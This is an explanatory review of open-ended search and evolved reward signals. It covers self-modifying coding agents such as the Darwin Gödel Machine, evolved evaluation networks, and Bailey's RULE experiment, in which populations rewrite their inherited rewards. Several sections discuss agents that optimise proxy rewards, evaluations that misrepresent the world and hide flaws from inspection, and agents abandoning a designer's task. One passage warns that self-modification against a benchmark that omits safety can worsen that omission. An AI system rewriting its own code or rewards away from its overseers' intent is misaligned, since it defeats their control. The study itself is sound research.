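More recent work applies open-ended search to software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test, in which agents edit their own code and each new version is scored on a coding benchmark.

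The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the language model's weights frozen and evolves the Python code around the model: its tools, its instructions and the order in which it does things. The system is therefore not neuroevolution as the first section defined it, though it uses the same cycle of variation and selection.

The run starts with one agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the program picks a parent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring, but every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The program tests each copy on ten tasks and gives the more promising copies a longer test. A copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The changes that evolved included finer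 editing tools and a routine that tries a task several times and picks the best attempt.

The archive improved the results. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a version that always built on its latest agent did worse. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse, and its progress soon tapered off.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can also rewrite the routine that turns failure logs into instructions for the next change. In the original system, people wrote this routine and it stayed fixed. The table shows both systems' scores, with medians of five runs for Hyperagents.

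| System and test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench (repairing Python software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% |
| Hyperagents, designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

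Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, so part of its progress did not carry over to the full benchmark. The first hyperagent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so a fairer comparison is with an existing human-written reviewer program, which scored 63.0%. Hyperagents also beat a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the new tasks. That difference was not statistically significant, but hyperagents have the advantage of not needing to be adapted by hand.

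The gains carry over to other language models. The best agent for SWE-bench evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model.

Other successors change how the search picks and judges its agents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves the evaluators along with the agents. In one experiment, the program gave a new reviewer the machine-written papers that its predecessor had wrongly accepted. The new reviewer was then equally strict with papers by machines and by people. The evaluators must still agree with a set of known answers that the search cannot change.

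These systems are less open than POET in that they don't invent new tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine invents only new ways of solving tasks, so its benchmark works as a fitness function and carries the same risks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out something people want, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the omission worse.

### Do these systems level off?

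Evolution on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years, but artificial systems tend to settle on a few types and stop producing new ones, as Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018) observe in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*. They name three barriers: diversity collapses, complexity stops growing, and no new kinds of individual emerge in the way that multicellular organisms did on Earth.

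They attribute the second barrier to how the benefits and penalties of complexity scale. On a fixed task, each addition to a network or organism brings less benefit than the one before, so even a tiny constant penalty eventually outweighs it. If one more unit of complexity is worth 1/c to an organism that already has c units, and carries a penalty of 0.01, growth stops at 100 units. Making the penalty ten times smaller only moves the limit to 1,000. Competition can remove the limit, because the benefit then depends on the rivals. A plant gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, whether they are one metre tall or ten. Even so, growth continues only if the penalty for complexity doesn't rise faster than the benefit.

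Guttenberg and colleagues argue that neural networks have no built-in limit of this kind. In image recognition, speech and translation, errors fell steadily as researchers added data and enlarged the networks, with no sign that the learning method was reaching a limit. In those cases, however, the complexity was already in the data. Networks that play against themselves generate some complexity of their own, but the rules of the game still limit what they can discover, so a network that plays StarCraft II or Go will not learn an unrelated skill such as knitting, however well it plays.

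Experiments with changing tasks fit this account. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty still began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to both the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. The original POET stopped producing useful new courses after about 20,000 iterations, while *Enhanced POET* was still adding them when its experiment ended at 60,000. It measured this by counting courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any earlier walker and that some walker later solved.

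The enhanced version lasted longer mainly because its designers stopped specifying the obstacles. Instead, a small evolving network of the kind that drew Picbreeder's pictures set the height of the ground at every point, so a course could have almost any shape. Nobody could list every type of obstacle before the run, as the original designers could have done. Wang and colleagues still expect the enhanced version to run out of new problems eventually, because a walker can physically cross only a limited number of kinds of ground.

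Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, think the obstacle lies deeper than a shortage of terrain or data. In their view, current systems mostly search among concepts that people supplied, using tests that people supplied. They call the difficulty of inventing lasting new concepts the vocabulary gap. A new concept π has to pay for itself across a family of tasks:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

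L(π) is the length of the concept's description. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search can find within its budget, and L′(f) is the same length once the concept is available. If a concept takes 100 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 50 symbols to 30, it reduces the total length for ten tasks (from 500 symbols to 400) but increases it for four (from 200 to 220). The concept must also let the search solve some tasks that it could not solve before.

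The second difficulty, the verifier gap, is that a concept's value may appear only in tasks that nobody could state without it. Entropy and the gene are two of the paper's examples. A search scored on a fixed benchmark would discard such a concept before it had proved useful.

Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels. Systems at the first level answer questions directly, those at the second improve their answers against a fixed test, and those at the third build some reusable concepts within a framework that people provide. A system at the fourth level would invent its own concepts and revise its own tests. In July 2026 they considered systems including the Darwin and Red Queen Gödel Machines and found none that clearly belonged at the fourth level. They do not expect larger models or more computation to close the gaps, whereas Guttenberg and colleagues write that data and computing time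 appear to limit how much a network can learn.

Cao and Yang support the ladder with argument and classification, not an experiment, and its central distinction is less sharp than it looks. Whether a task needs a new concept depends on the search budget, because a larger search might find a longer solution in the old vocabulary. More computation could therefore solve some of the tasks that Cao and Yang say require invention. Their case is stronger for the verifier gap, since more searching does not help a system whose test rejects the right answer.

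*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that if an agent's outside resources are fixed, including its language model and the feedback it receives, rewriting its own code cannot let it compute anything that those resources did not already make computable in principle. This loose limit gives no estimate of how soon progress will slow, and it no longer applies if the environment keeps supplying new information.

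No finite experiment can show that a system will never level off, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon, which an experiment can test. By that standard, AdA was open-ended for about a month. In the systems that have levelled off, the limit came at least partly from something the designer had fixed. POET also used the same formula on every course to reward its walkers for moving forward. Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that truly open-ended search would eventually have to let the reward function change as well.

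## How a network comes to have rewards of its own

A population can evolve its own reward, instead of relying on a written formula like POET's, if the genome encodes a mechanism that turns what an agent senses into a learning signal. Agents whose signal helps them learn useful behaviour leave more offspring, so that signal spreads.

### Fitness comes too late to learn from

An agent cannot learn from its own fitness, because its total number of offspring is not known until its life ends. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Learning and Evolution*, point out that evolution gets one value per life, whereas the agent receives sensory information at every moment. But this information is about things like light and distance, which show only very indirectly how well the agent is doing or what it should change. Evolution can solve this problem by producing networks that turn sensory information into signals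 of good and bad.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why at least part of this machinery must be inborn. An agent that learns needs a way to evaluate whether each change in its behaviour is an improvement. If it had learned how to make that evaluation, it would have needed another evaluation to guide that learning, and so on. The chain can end only in an evaluation that the agent did not learn.

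Animals seem to inherit curiosity as well as hunger and pain. Singh and colleagues review evidence against an influential theory in psychology, which held that animals learn to be curious because exploring has led to food. A learned reward fades unless the animal keeps experiencing it together with food or another basic reward, but exploring stays rewarding without this. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that exploring brings other rewards. Under some conditions hungry rats explore a new space instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar to look out of a window.

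*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a simple model to show how much a learning signal can help evolution. The model is a network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations works, and all the others are equally useless, so selection has nothing to favour until a genome is exactly right. Hinton and Nowlan then allowed a gene to have a third value, "?", which lets the network set that connection itself by guessing at random, up to 1,000 times in its life.

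A genome with ten correct genes and ten question marks has only 1,024 combinations to try and about a 62% chance of success. With one more correct gene and one fewer question mark, the chance rises to about 86%, so selection can favour genomes that are partly right. *Genetic algorithms and artificial life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1994) reports that the search found fully correct genomes when networks could learn, and never found one when they could not.

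However, the networks in this model did not need a reward of their own. Batali and Grundy object that the experimenters decided when a network had found the answer and should stop guessing. The model therefore shows how useful a reliable signal is, but not how a lineage could acquire one.

Learning also has drawbacks. Nolfi and Floreano note that a learner behaves badly until it has learned, may learn the wrong thing, and may injure itself in the meantime. So if the surroundings stay the same for long enough, selection favours individuals born with the behaviour their ancestors had to learn. This is part of what biologists call the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. This affects inherited rewards, since an agent that already behaves well has less use for a signal to learn from.

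### Agents that inherit an evaluation

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let evolution determine the learning signal. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. The world has no fitness function, and an agent reproduces once it has stored enough energy and dies if its energy or health runs out.

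Each agent has two small networks. The action network chooses where to move, and the evaluation network turns the agent's current situation into a single number. The genome contains the weights of the evaluation network, which stay fixed for life, and the starting weights of the action network, which change through learning. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It runs the evaluation network on what the agent now senses, which gives a number Eₜ.
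2. It subtracts the number from the previous step, so the learning signal is r = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁.
3. If r is positive, it adjusts the action network to make the last move more likely in the same situation. If r is negative, it makes that move less likely.
4. It runs the action network to choose the next move.

Suppose an agent's evaluation network multiplies the signal from a plant to the north by 2. In a recent version of this world, the signal is 0.67 when the plant is three cells away and 0.83 when it is two cells away. If the agent steps north, its evaluation rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so it learns to approach plants. For a mutant with a weight of −2, the same step would lower the evaluation from −1.33 to −1.67, so it would learn to avoid plants. Neither agent has information that plants contain energy. The first kind of evaluation becomes common because agents with the second kind tend to starve.

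Ackley and Littman compared agents that both evolved and learned with agents that did only one of these, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that moved at random. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and left out many of their settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with published code. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping a trial when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

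| Population | Mean steps survived | Median | Trials still going at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 844 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 | 799 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 748 | 92 |

The order of the three main populations matches the original. Adding evolution to learning gave a small advantage of about 61 steps, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Changing the agent's design made a bigger difference than inheritance did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of weighted rules, agents that learned but did not evolve survived for 1,149.1 steps on average, longer than networks that did both.

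These short trials mostly test the early stages of evolution, before selection has had much time to improve an evaluation. Some of Ackley and Littman's observations came from runs of more than three million steps. The success of learning alone may also seem odd, because agents that inherit nothing presumably have random evaluation networks. This may be because a trial continues as long as any agent is alive, so a few agents that happened to have a useful evaluation could keep it going.

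In the long runs, the importance of the inherited evaluation changed. Ackley and Littman tracked the genes that affect how agents respond to food. If a gene matters for survival, selection removes most of its mutations, so it stays much the same across the population. Mitchell and Forrest report that in earlier generations the genes for evaluating nearby food were stable, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied. Later the pattern reversed. At first agents needed the evaluation to learn to approach food, but their descendants were born approaching it.

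Once good behaviour was inborn, the inherited reward that guided learning could deteriorate without much harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because the inborn behaviour protects a bad reward from selection. Shielding is a problem for a designer who infers an agent's rewards from what it does, because an agent may approach food by instinct even though its inherited reward no longer favours food.

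### Why the best reward is often not fitness

A learning signal could in principle copy fitness exactly, with one point for each offspring. Singh and colleagues (2010) asked which reward evolution should favour if it could choose any that the agent's machinery can represent. Their answer is an optimisation problem:

r* = arg max over r ∈ R_A of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

A is the agent, including its learning method and all its limitations, and R_A is the set of reward functions it could have. P is the range of environments that agents of its kind may face, with the probability of each, and E is one environment drawn from that range. Over its lifetime in E with reward function r, A produces a history h of everything it sensed and did. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and chance events. The optimal reward function r* is the one in R_A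 with the highest average fitness.

The formula describes one search inside another. During its life, an agent learns what is particular to its environment, such as where the food is. The search over rewards, which evolution carries out in nature, can only pick up what holds across many environments, such as the fact that food is worth finding. R_A always includes the reward that copies fitness, so the optimal reward can't do worse than the copy on average. Singh and colleagues showed in two simulated worlds that the optimal reward can do much better.

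The first world was a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location.

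In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function in this version differed from the best one that rewarded only eating:

| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
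| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the best reward, a hungry agent could briefly reduce its penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 by opening a box. It therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes it could not eat from, and so had learned the way to each of them by the time food appeared. It also ran back and forth between the boxes, which was usually quicker than waiting an average of ten steps for one to close. An agent rewarded only for eating tended to stay beside a single box.

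A reward for play helps only in the right amount. Some of the other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat. If food had never arrived, the best reward would have kept its agent opening empty boxes for its whole life.

In the second world, the agent's own senses were the obstacle. A worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors, and the agent could not detect it from anywhere else. Once the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its moves with a learned model of the world that used only what it currently sensed, so it could not keep track of which corridors it had already checked. Singh and colleagues considered rewards of the form

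reward = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The weight β_F sets how rewarding it is to eat, and β_c sets how rewarding it is to do something the agent has not done recently. The table shows averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
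|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before, which was the one place the next worm could not be. An agent that moved at random at least reached other corridors. The agent with the best reward searched the corridors systematically and ate nearly seven times as many worms as the random agent.

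The search selected rewards purely for the number of worms eaten. Under the best reward, repeating an action after 50 steps earns 0.97 and eating adds only 0.147, so someone who inspected it without knowing its history would probably misjudge what selection had favoured.

Both experiments used a near-exhaustive computer search rather than an evolving population. Singh and colleagues also included the measure of recency because they expected a reward for exploring to help. Their results show that selection can favour such a reward when it is available, but not that evolution would invent it. *Learning To Win, Lose And Cooperate Through Reward Signal Evolution*, a later study that did evolve reward signals, reports some solutions that a person writing a reward by hand would probably not have chosen.

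### From hunger to play

The box experiment shows why Singh and colleagues treat the difference between extrinsic rewards, such as food, and intrinsic ones, such as play, as a matter of degree. The search produced rewards for both eating and opening boxes because both raised average fitness. Eating raised it immediately, while opening boxes raised it later, through what the agent learned. Sex is likewise more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but even sex only predicts it.

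Evolution needs these intermediate rewards because learners are limited. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that a creature with a complete understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only to maximise its expected number of descendants. A creature without that understanding does better if it wants food and sex directly. In one of the two experiments the agents lacked time, and in the other they could not see the worm. The best reward in each case made up for that limitation.

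An engineer who wants to help a limited learner without changing its goal can add shaping rewards, extra rewards that speed up learning but leave the best possible behaviour unchanged. Their influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues argue that shaping rewards could not have helped the worm-eater. The behaviour it derived from its flawed model was itself the problem, so it needed a lasting reason to explore.

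Their result also complicates the standard advice, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook, to reward a robot for what it achieves and not for how it achieves it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect points for a subgoal and never reach the real goal. A long search can find rewards for methods that do serve the goal, but the agent then pursues those methods for their own sake. This widens the gap that Ecoffet and colleagues describe between what the search selects for and what the agent pursues. In these experiments the gap made the agents more successful, so selection would tend to preserve it.

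### Evaluations that misrepresent the world

Singh and colleagues chose the features on which a reward could depend, and Ackley and Littman gave the evaluation network direct readings of health and energy. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a useful evaluation could evolve without such obvious clues. They built three abstract worlds, each with sixteen states and four actions. An agent's only input was the number of its current state, written as four binary digits. Each state had a fitness of −1, 0 or 1. The agent never received this value, which affected only how many offspring it was likely to have.

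The experiments used populations of 60 evolving agents and three designs for choosing an action. In the direct design, a network outputs the action. In the prediction design, a network gives each possible action a score, and the agent favours the highest. The model design uses one network to predict the next state and a second to score that prediction. Each design came in an inborn version, with fixed weights, and a learning version. Every learning version had an evaluation network that agents inherited and could not change. The table shows average fitness per action after 200 generations, first for inborn behaviour and then for agents that learned over 500 rounds, with ten runs of each.

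| World | Direct | Prediction | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 → 0.627 | 0.771 → 0.616 | 0.534 → 0.479 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 → 0.499 | 0.594 → 0.430 | 0.333 → 0.294 |
| Small-world | 0.441 → 0.632 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.383 → 0.545 |

An inherited reward is not always worth having, even for an agent that can learn. Learning clearly helped only in small-world, and there only in the direct and model designs. The scores include the mistakes agents made while learning, so learning improves a score only if its benefits outweigh those mistakes. They could in small-world because the task splits well into two parts. The rules for which states are good and where each action leads are both fairly simple, but the best action in each state is harder to work out because it depends on both. Evolution could therefore shape how agents evaluated states while each agent learned the consequences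 of its actions. In count-flip, good actions were easy enough to inherit directly, while both parts of mod-inc were already difficult.

The evolved evaluations were also inaccurate. In small-world, the direct agents' evaluations reached a correlation of just over 0.7 with true fitness, where 1 is a perfect match. Batali and Grundy found that some errors were useful. One agent was in state 12, a good state, and had to choose where to go next. Its learning method treated any evaluation above 0.5 as good and anything else as bad.

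| Action | Next state | True fitness | Evaluation | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 3 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 | bad |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 | good |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 | bad |

State 14 is no better than state 15, but the evaluation network rated it far too highly. This error taught the agent to choose action 1 and so avoid state 13. The agent could not have used an accurate signal, which would have three levels, because it can tell only good from bad. If the network had counted only states with a fitness of 1 as good, all four actions would have seemed equally bad, and the agent would have had no reason to avoid the harmful ones. If it had also counted every state with a fitness of 0 as good, the agent could not have learned to prefer the best states elsewhere. From state 5, for example, two actions lead to a state worth 1 and two lead to states worth 0.

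The evaluation network's errors closely fit the structure of small-world. No action there leads from one state worth 1 to another, so an agent that has just reached a good state always moves next to a state worth less. The network overrated states 2, 10 and 14, each of which is one move from a different good state.

The same errors could have caused problems in state 9, where the evaluation network rated state 10 as highly as state 12, although only state 12 is worth 1. But the agent was born with a strong tendency to choose the action that leads to state 12, and it kept that tendency after learning, which made up for the weakness in its reward.

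Batali and Grundy saw distortions in every simulation, but they inferred the benefits of those distortions from cases like these. A more direct test would replace an agent's evaluation network with an accurate one and measure whether the agent's fitness falls. The argument about state 12 also depends on a learning method that ignores how good or bad an outcome is. The error would be less useful with a method that used the full range of values.

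In the model design, the distortions spread beyond the evaluation to the model network's predictions. The network's average error rose slightly over the generations while the agents' fitness improved, even though it learned from the states that actually followed each action and so should have become more accurate. In one agent, the network had inherited such a strong tendency to output 1 as the first digit that it confused each state from 0 to 7 with the state eight places higher. The two states in each of these pairs always have the same fitness in small-world, so the mistake halved the number of states the agent had to evaluate without losing any information about fitness.

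Batali and Grundy trace this to the early generations. Evaluation networks were then almost random, so accurate predictions were of no use to them, and selection favoured any pair of networks whose errors happened to combine to produce good actions. Later evaluation networks evolved to work with distorted predictions. Such an agent is hard to inspect because either network would be misleading on its own. The evaluation network in that agent gave low scores to states 0 and 4, which are among the best states in its world, but the agent's model never predicted either state.

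Evaluations also became more accurate when agents depended on them more. In the prediction design, agents that learned for 100 rounds in count-flip or mod-inc had evaluations almost unrelated to true fitness, because they relied on inherited behaviour. Batali and Grundy then gave all newborns random prediction networks, so they could do well only by learning. The agents performed much worse, but their evaluations matched true fitness more closely.

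This result supports Ackley and Littman's account of shielding, in which selection keeps an inherited reward useful only where agents still have to learn from it. A population can therefore behave well for generations with a reward that would teach its agents the wrong things, and the fault may appear only when the surroundings change and agents have to learn again.

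## A population that rewrites its own rewards

An inherited reward that suits one environment can become harmful in another. Bailey built a simulated world to test whether a population could correct such a reward without a designer's help or a second attempt after extinction. The method, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), lets a mother's experience change the rewards its offspring inherit. In the main experiment, the population starts with a reward for an activity that gradually becomes fatal.

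### Bodies of their own, one shared network

The inhabitants, called Ents, are spheres that move over a flat surface and eat plants, which grow using light. Everything an Ent does uses energy. When its stored energy runs out, it burns its own body mass, and it dies if too little mass is left. It also dies at its maximum age, initially 200 simulated seconds. A large, well-fed Ent can become ready to reproduce, and then gives birth when another Ent touches it. Any Ent can be a mother or a father, and the simulation uses no fitness function to select which Ents reproduce. Each run begins with 100 Ents and 100 plants.

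All the Ents share one neural network. Every 0.02 seconds, it chooses each Ent's actions, such as turning, biting or picking something up. Its inputs come from 17 rays that detect objects ahead and from 22 other readings, including stored energy and the presence of other Ents. The program trains the network with PPO on the Ents' pooled experience, and in most of the experiments this training never stops.

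The network therefore does not evolve. An Ent inherits genes for its body and a set of rewards, but no network weights. None of the network's inputs indicate which rewards an Ent has inherited, so two Ents with different rewards act alike in the same situation. A change in one Ent's rewards can affect behaviour only by slightly shifting what the whole population learns.

### A reward with seven parts

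At each time step, an Ent receives the reward

R = f·θ_food + b·θ_birth + p·θ_pain + ΔC₁·θ₁ + ΔC₂·θ₂ + ΔC₃·θ₃ + ΔC₄·θ₄

Here f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring produced and p is pain, which comes from collisions, bites and early death. Each ΔC is the change in how much the Ent holds of one of four things it can give to others. Each coefficient θ sets how much its part of the reward counts.

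| Part of the reward | Starting coefficient |
|---|---|
| Producing offspring | 1 |
| Eating | 0.3 |
| Picking up coins | 0.3 |
| Processed food, services such as grooming, and skills | 0.1 each |
| Pain | −1, never changes |

Bailey used trial and error to find values that would keep a population going in steady conditions and make the Ents collect coins. During this first stage of training, the program restarted the world whenever the population died out, but in the experiments that followed, extinction ended the run.

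Coins are deliberately useless. They contain no energy, and an Ent that fetches them loses time it could have spent eating or mating. The assigned reward for each coin is nonetheless 0.3. A batch falls every ten seconds, and the program removes any coin not picked up within 20 seconds.

### How RULE changes a reward

Along with its coefficients, each Ent inherits a set of expectations. These record how much of each reward an Ent can expect to have collected by a given age, in bands of 20 seconds. Bailey obtained the first expectations by running the trained population for 10,000 seconds without further learning. RULE then works as follows for every part of the reward except pain:

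1. The program adds up the reward that an Ent collects during its life.
2. When the Ent gives birth, the program compares this total with the expectation for the mother's age.
3. If the total is higher, the program raises the coefficient by a fixed step β and the expectation for that age by a fixed step α. If the total is lower, it reduces both by the same steps.
4. The child inherits the new coefficients and expectations from its mother.

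For coins, β is 0.0114. The other numbers in this example are invented. A mother gives birth at 90 seconds old with a coin coefficient of 0.3, an expected coin reward of 2.4 and an α of 0.2.

| Coins the mother collected | Coin reward | Child's coefficient | Child's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.3114 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.2886 | 2.2 |

A surplus of one coin raises the coefficient as much as a surplus of a hundred. The moving expectation keeps the coefficient from rising forever. If every mother in this line collected ten coins by the same age, the expectation would overtake the reward after seven births, and the coefficient would level off near 0.38. Bailey found that if β was too large, coefficients always went to their maximum or minimum.

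These steps don't depend on whether an activity is useful, so a mother that wasted its time on coins still passes on a higher reward for them. Differences in the number of births correct this. Suppose half the mothers collect more coins than expected and have one child each, while the other half collect fewer and have two each. For every 50 upward steps there are then 100 downward ones, and the average newborn's coefficient falls by 0.0038. Bailey describes this as a majority vote. In Ackley and Littman's world, by contrast, evaluations changed by mutation, and a parent's experience had no effect on them.

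### The coins challenge

Bailey first measured how many coins were fatal to a population that had stopped learning. A constant supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds did not affect survival, and 50 or more always led to extinction. In the main experiment, the supply started at ten coins every ten seconds and rose steadily, at one of two rates, for up to 20,000 seconds. It passed 50 after about 2,900 seconds at the faster rate and about 4,100 at the slower. Bailey varied whether the network kept learning, whether the genes for the body could evolve, and whether RULE could change the rewards.

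| What could change | Faster rise: survived | Mean time to extinction | Slower rise: survived | Mean time to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 5,020 s | 0 of 10 | 6,192 s |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 3,920 s | 0 of 10 | 4,940 s |
| Behaviour, by learning | 0 of 10 | 7,925 s | 0 of 10 | 9,970 s |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 5,940 s | 0 of 10 | 8,930 s |
| Behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | – | 8 of 10 | – |
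| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 0 of 12 | 7,340 s | 9 of 12 | – |

All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Learning without RULE postponed extinction by about 60%, but the Ents kept collecting coins until they died out. The final collapse was often sudden, because each death left more coins for the remaining Ents to chase.

With RULE and bodies held constant, 83% of populations survived the faster rise and 80% survived the slower one. The average coin coefficient in the surviving populations fell from 0.3 to 0.04 under the faster rise and to 0.03 under the slower one. The coefficients for eating and reproduction stayed close to their starting values, at 0.32 and 0.97. Ents still picked up coins that lay nearby but no longer left food or a mate to get them. Family lines with a higher reward for coins kept appearing and dying out.

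There were few runs, but the difference would rarely arise by chance. Under the faster rise, all ten survivors were among the 12 runs with RULE, and none were among the ten with learning alone. If RULE had no effect, the probability of this split would be about one in 10,000.

The reason learning alone failed is less clear. Bailey attributes the failure to the fact that learning always optimises for the same reward function. Yet that function did not strictly require the fatal behaviour. It also penalised early death and rewarded eating and reproduction, and Bailey acknowledges that collecting fewer coins would have earned more total reward. The network did not discover this before the population collapsed, though it might have done so with many restarts. Changing the reward was faster than finding better behaviour under the old one, and speed was decisive because each population had only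 one attempt.

### Vitamins, poisons and a dormant reward

Bailey next changed what coins did when an Ent picked them up. As "vitamins" they added energy and made reproduction more likely, and as "poisons" they did the opposite. A newborn Ent starts with one unit of stored energy.

| Type of coin | Change in energy | Chance of becoming ready to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger vitamin | +10 | × 5 |
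| Weaker vitamin | +0.5 | × 1.25 |
| Weaker poison | −0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Stronger poison | −2 | × 0.1 |

All 12 populations that received vitamins survived, six on a stronger vitamin and six on a weaker one. Their coin coefficient rose from 0.3 to its maximum of 1, in about 4,000 seconds with the stronger vitamin and 8,000 with the weaker. The coefficient for eating fell to 0.13 with the stronger vitamin and 0.04 with the weaker. The Ents ate far fewer plants and came to depend on the vitamins, whose supply Bailey controlled. Bailey did not stop the supply in any of the experiments.

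Poison was a harder test because the Ents began with a strong habit of collecting it, which had to fade before it killed them. When the supply of weaker poison rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived, and their coin coefficient dropped to 0.01. All 12 populations given the stronger poison died out, after 4,988 seconds on average. Their poison supply also rose faster, and Bailey blames the speed of the rise. But strength and speed changed together, so the results can't separate their effects. A caption in the paper's appendix adds to the doubt by describing the poison in the faster runs as the weaker kind.

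The last experiment tested a reward that had played no part in training. Bailey trained a new population in a world without coins and set its coin coefficient to 0.001. When ordinary coins appeared, Ents picked up a few by chance, but the coefficient stayed near zero and they avoided the area where coins fell. When vitamins appeared instead, the coefficient began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached 1 after about 15,000. By then the Ents had spread across the area where vitamins fell and were collecting them quickly.

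This shows that RULE can use a dormant reward, but Bailey had already put a term for coins in the formula. RULE can't add an eighth term for something the designer never listed. Bailey suggests that a future version could add terms when something surprising enough happens, but leaves open how.

### When bodies evolved as well

RULE stopped working under the faster rise once bodies could evolve. Bailey attributes this to the genes becoming more varied before their averages had time to improve. Harmful combinations of genes reduced the population more than helpful ones increased it, and the shrinking population then faced more coins per Ent. The runs with fixed rewards fit this account, since populations with evolving bodies died out sooner than those without in all four comparisons.

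Under the slower rise, 9 of 12 populations survived, and some found a different solution. In the example that Bailey describes, the population grew enormously after about 14,000 seconds, and its Ents eventually collected coins as fast as they fell. Collecting coins had killed their ancestors, but a large population of small, short-lived Ents could survive it. Average maximum mass had fallen from 25 to 13.6 kilograms and maximum age from 200 to 118 seconds. The Ents could also reproduce at 23% of their full mass, down from 75%, and had larger stomachs for their size.

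The coin coefficient was about 0.03 both in these survivors and in the populations that left many coins on the ground, so someone who saw only the coefficients could not have told the two outcomes apart.

### What remained under the designer's control

RULE was a failure for a designer who wanted coins. It removed about nine tenths of the assigned reward, and the populations that survived mostly did so by neglecting the task. Populations that could not revise the reward kept collecting coins until they died out. Bailey wanted populations to survive by neglecting the task, and designed the test so that they would if RULE worked. Bailey did not try to solve the separate problem of getting a population to keep doing a chosen task in this experiment.

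Bailey could no longer set the reward directly, but could still influence which reward spread by changing what picking up a coin did. The coin coefficient started at 0.3 in each case and ended at 0.03 or 0.04 when coins did nothing, 0.01 when they did harm and 1 when they helped.

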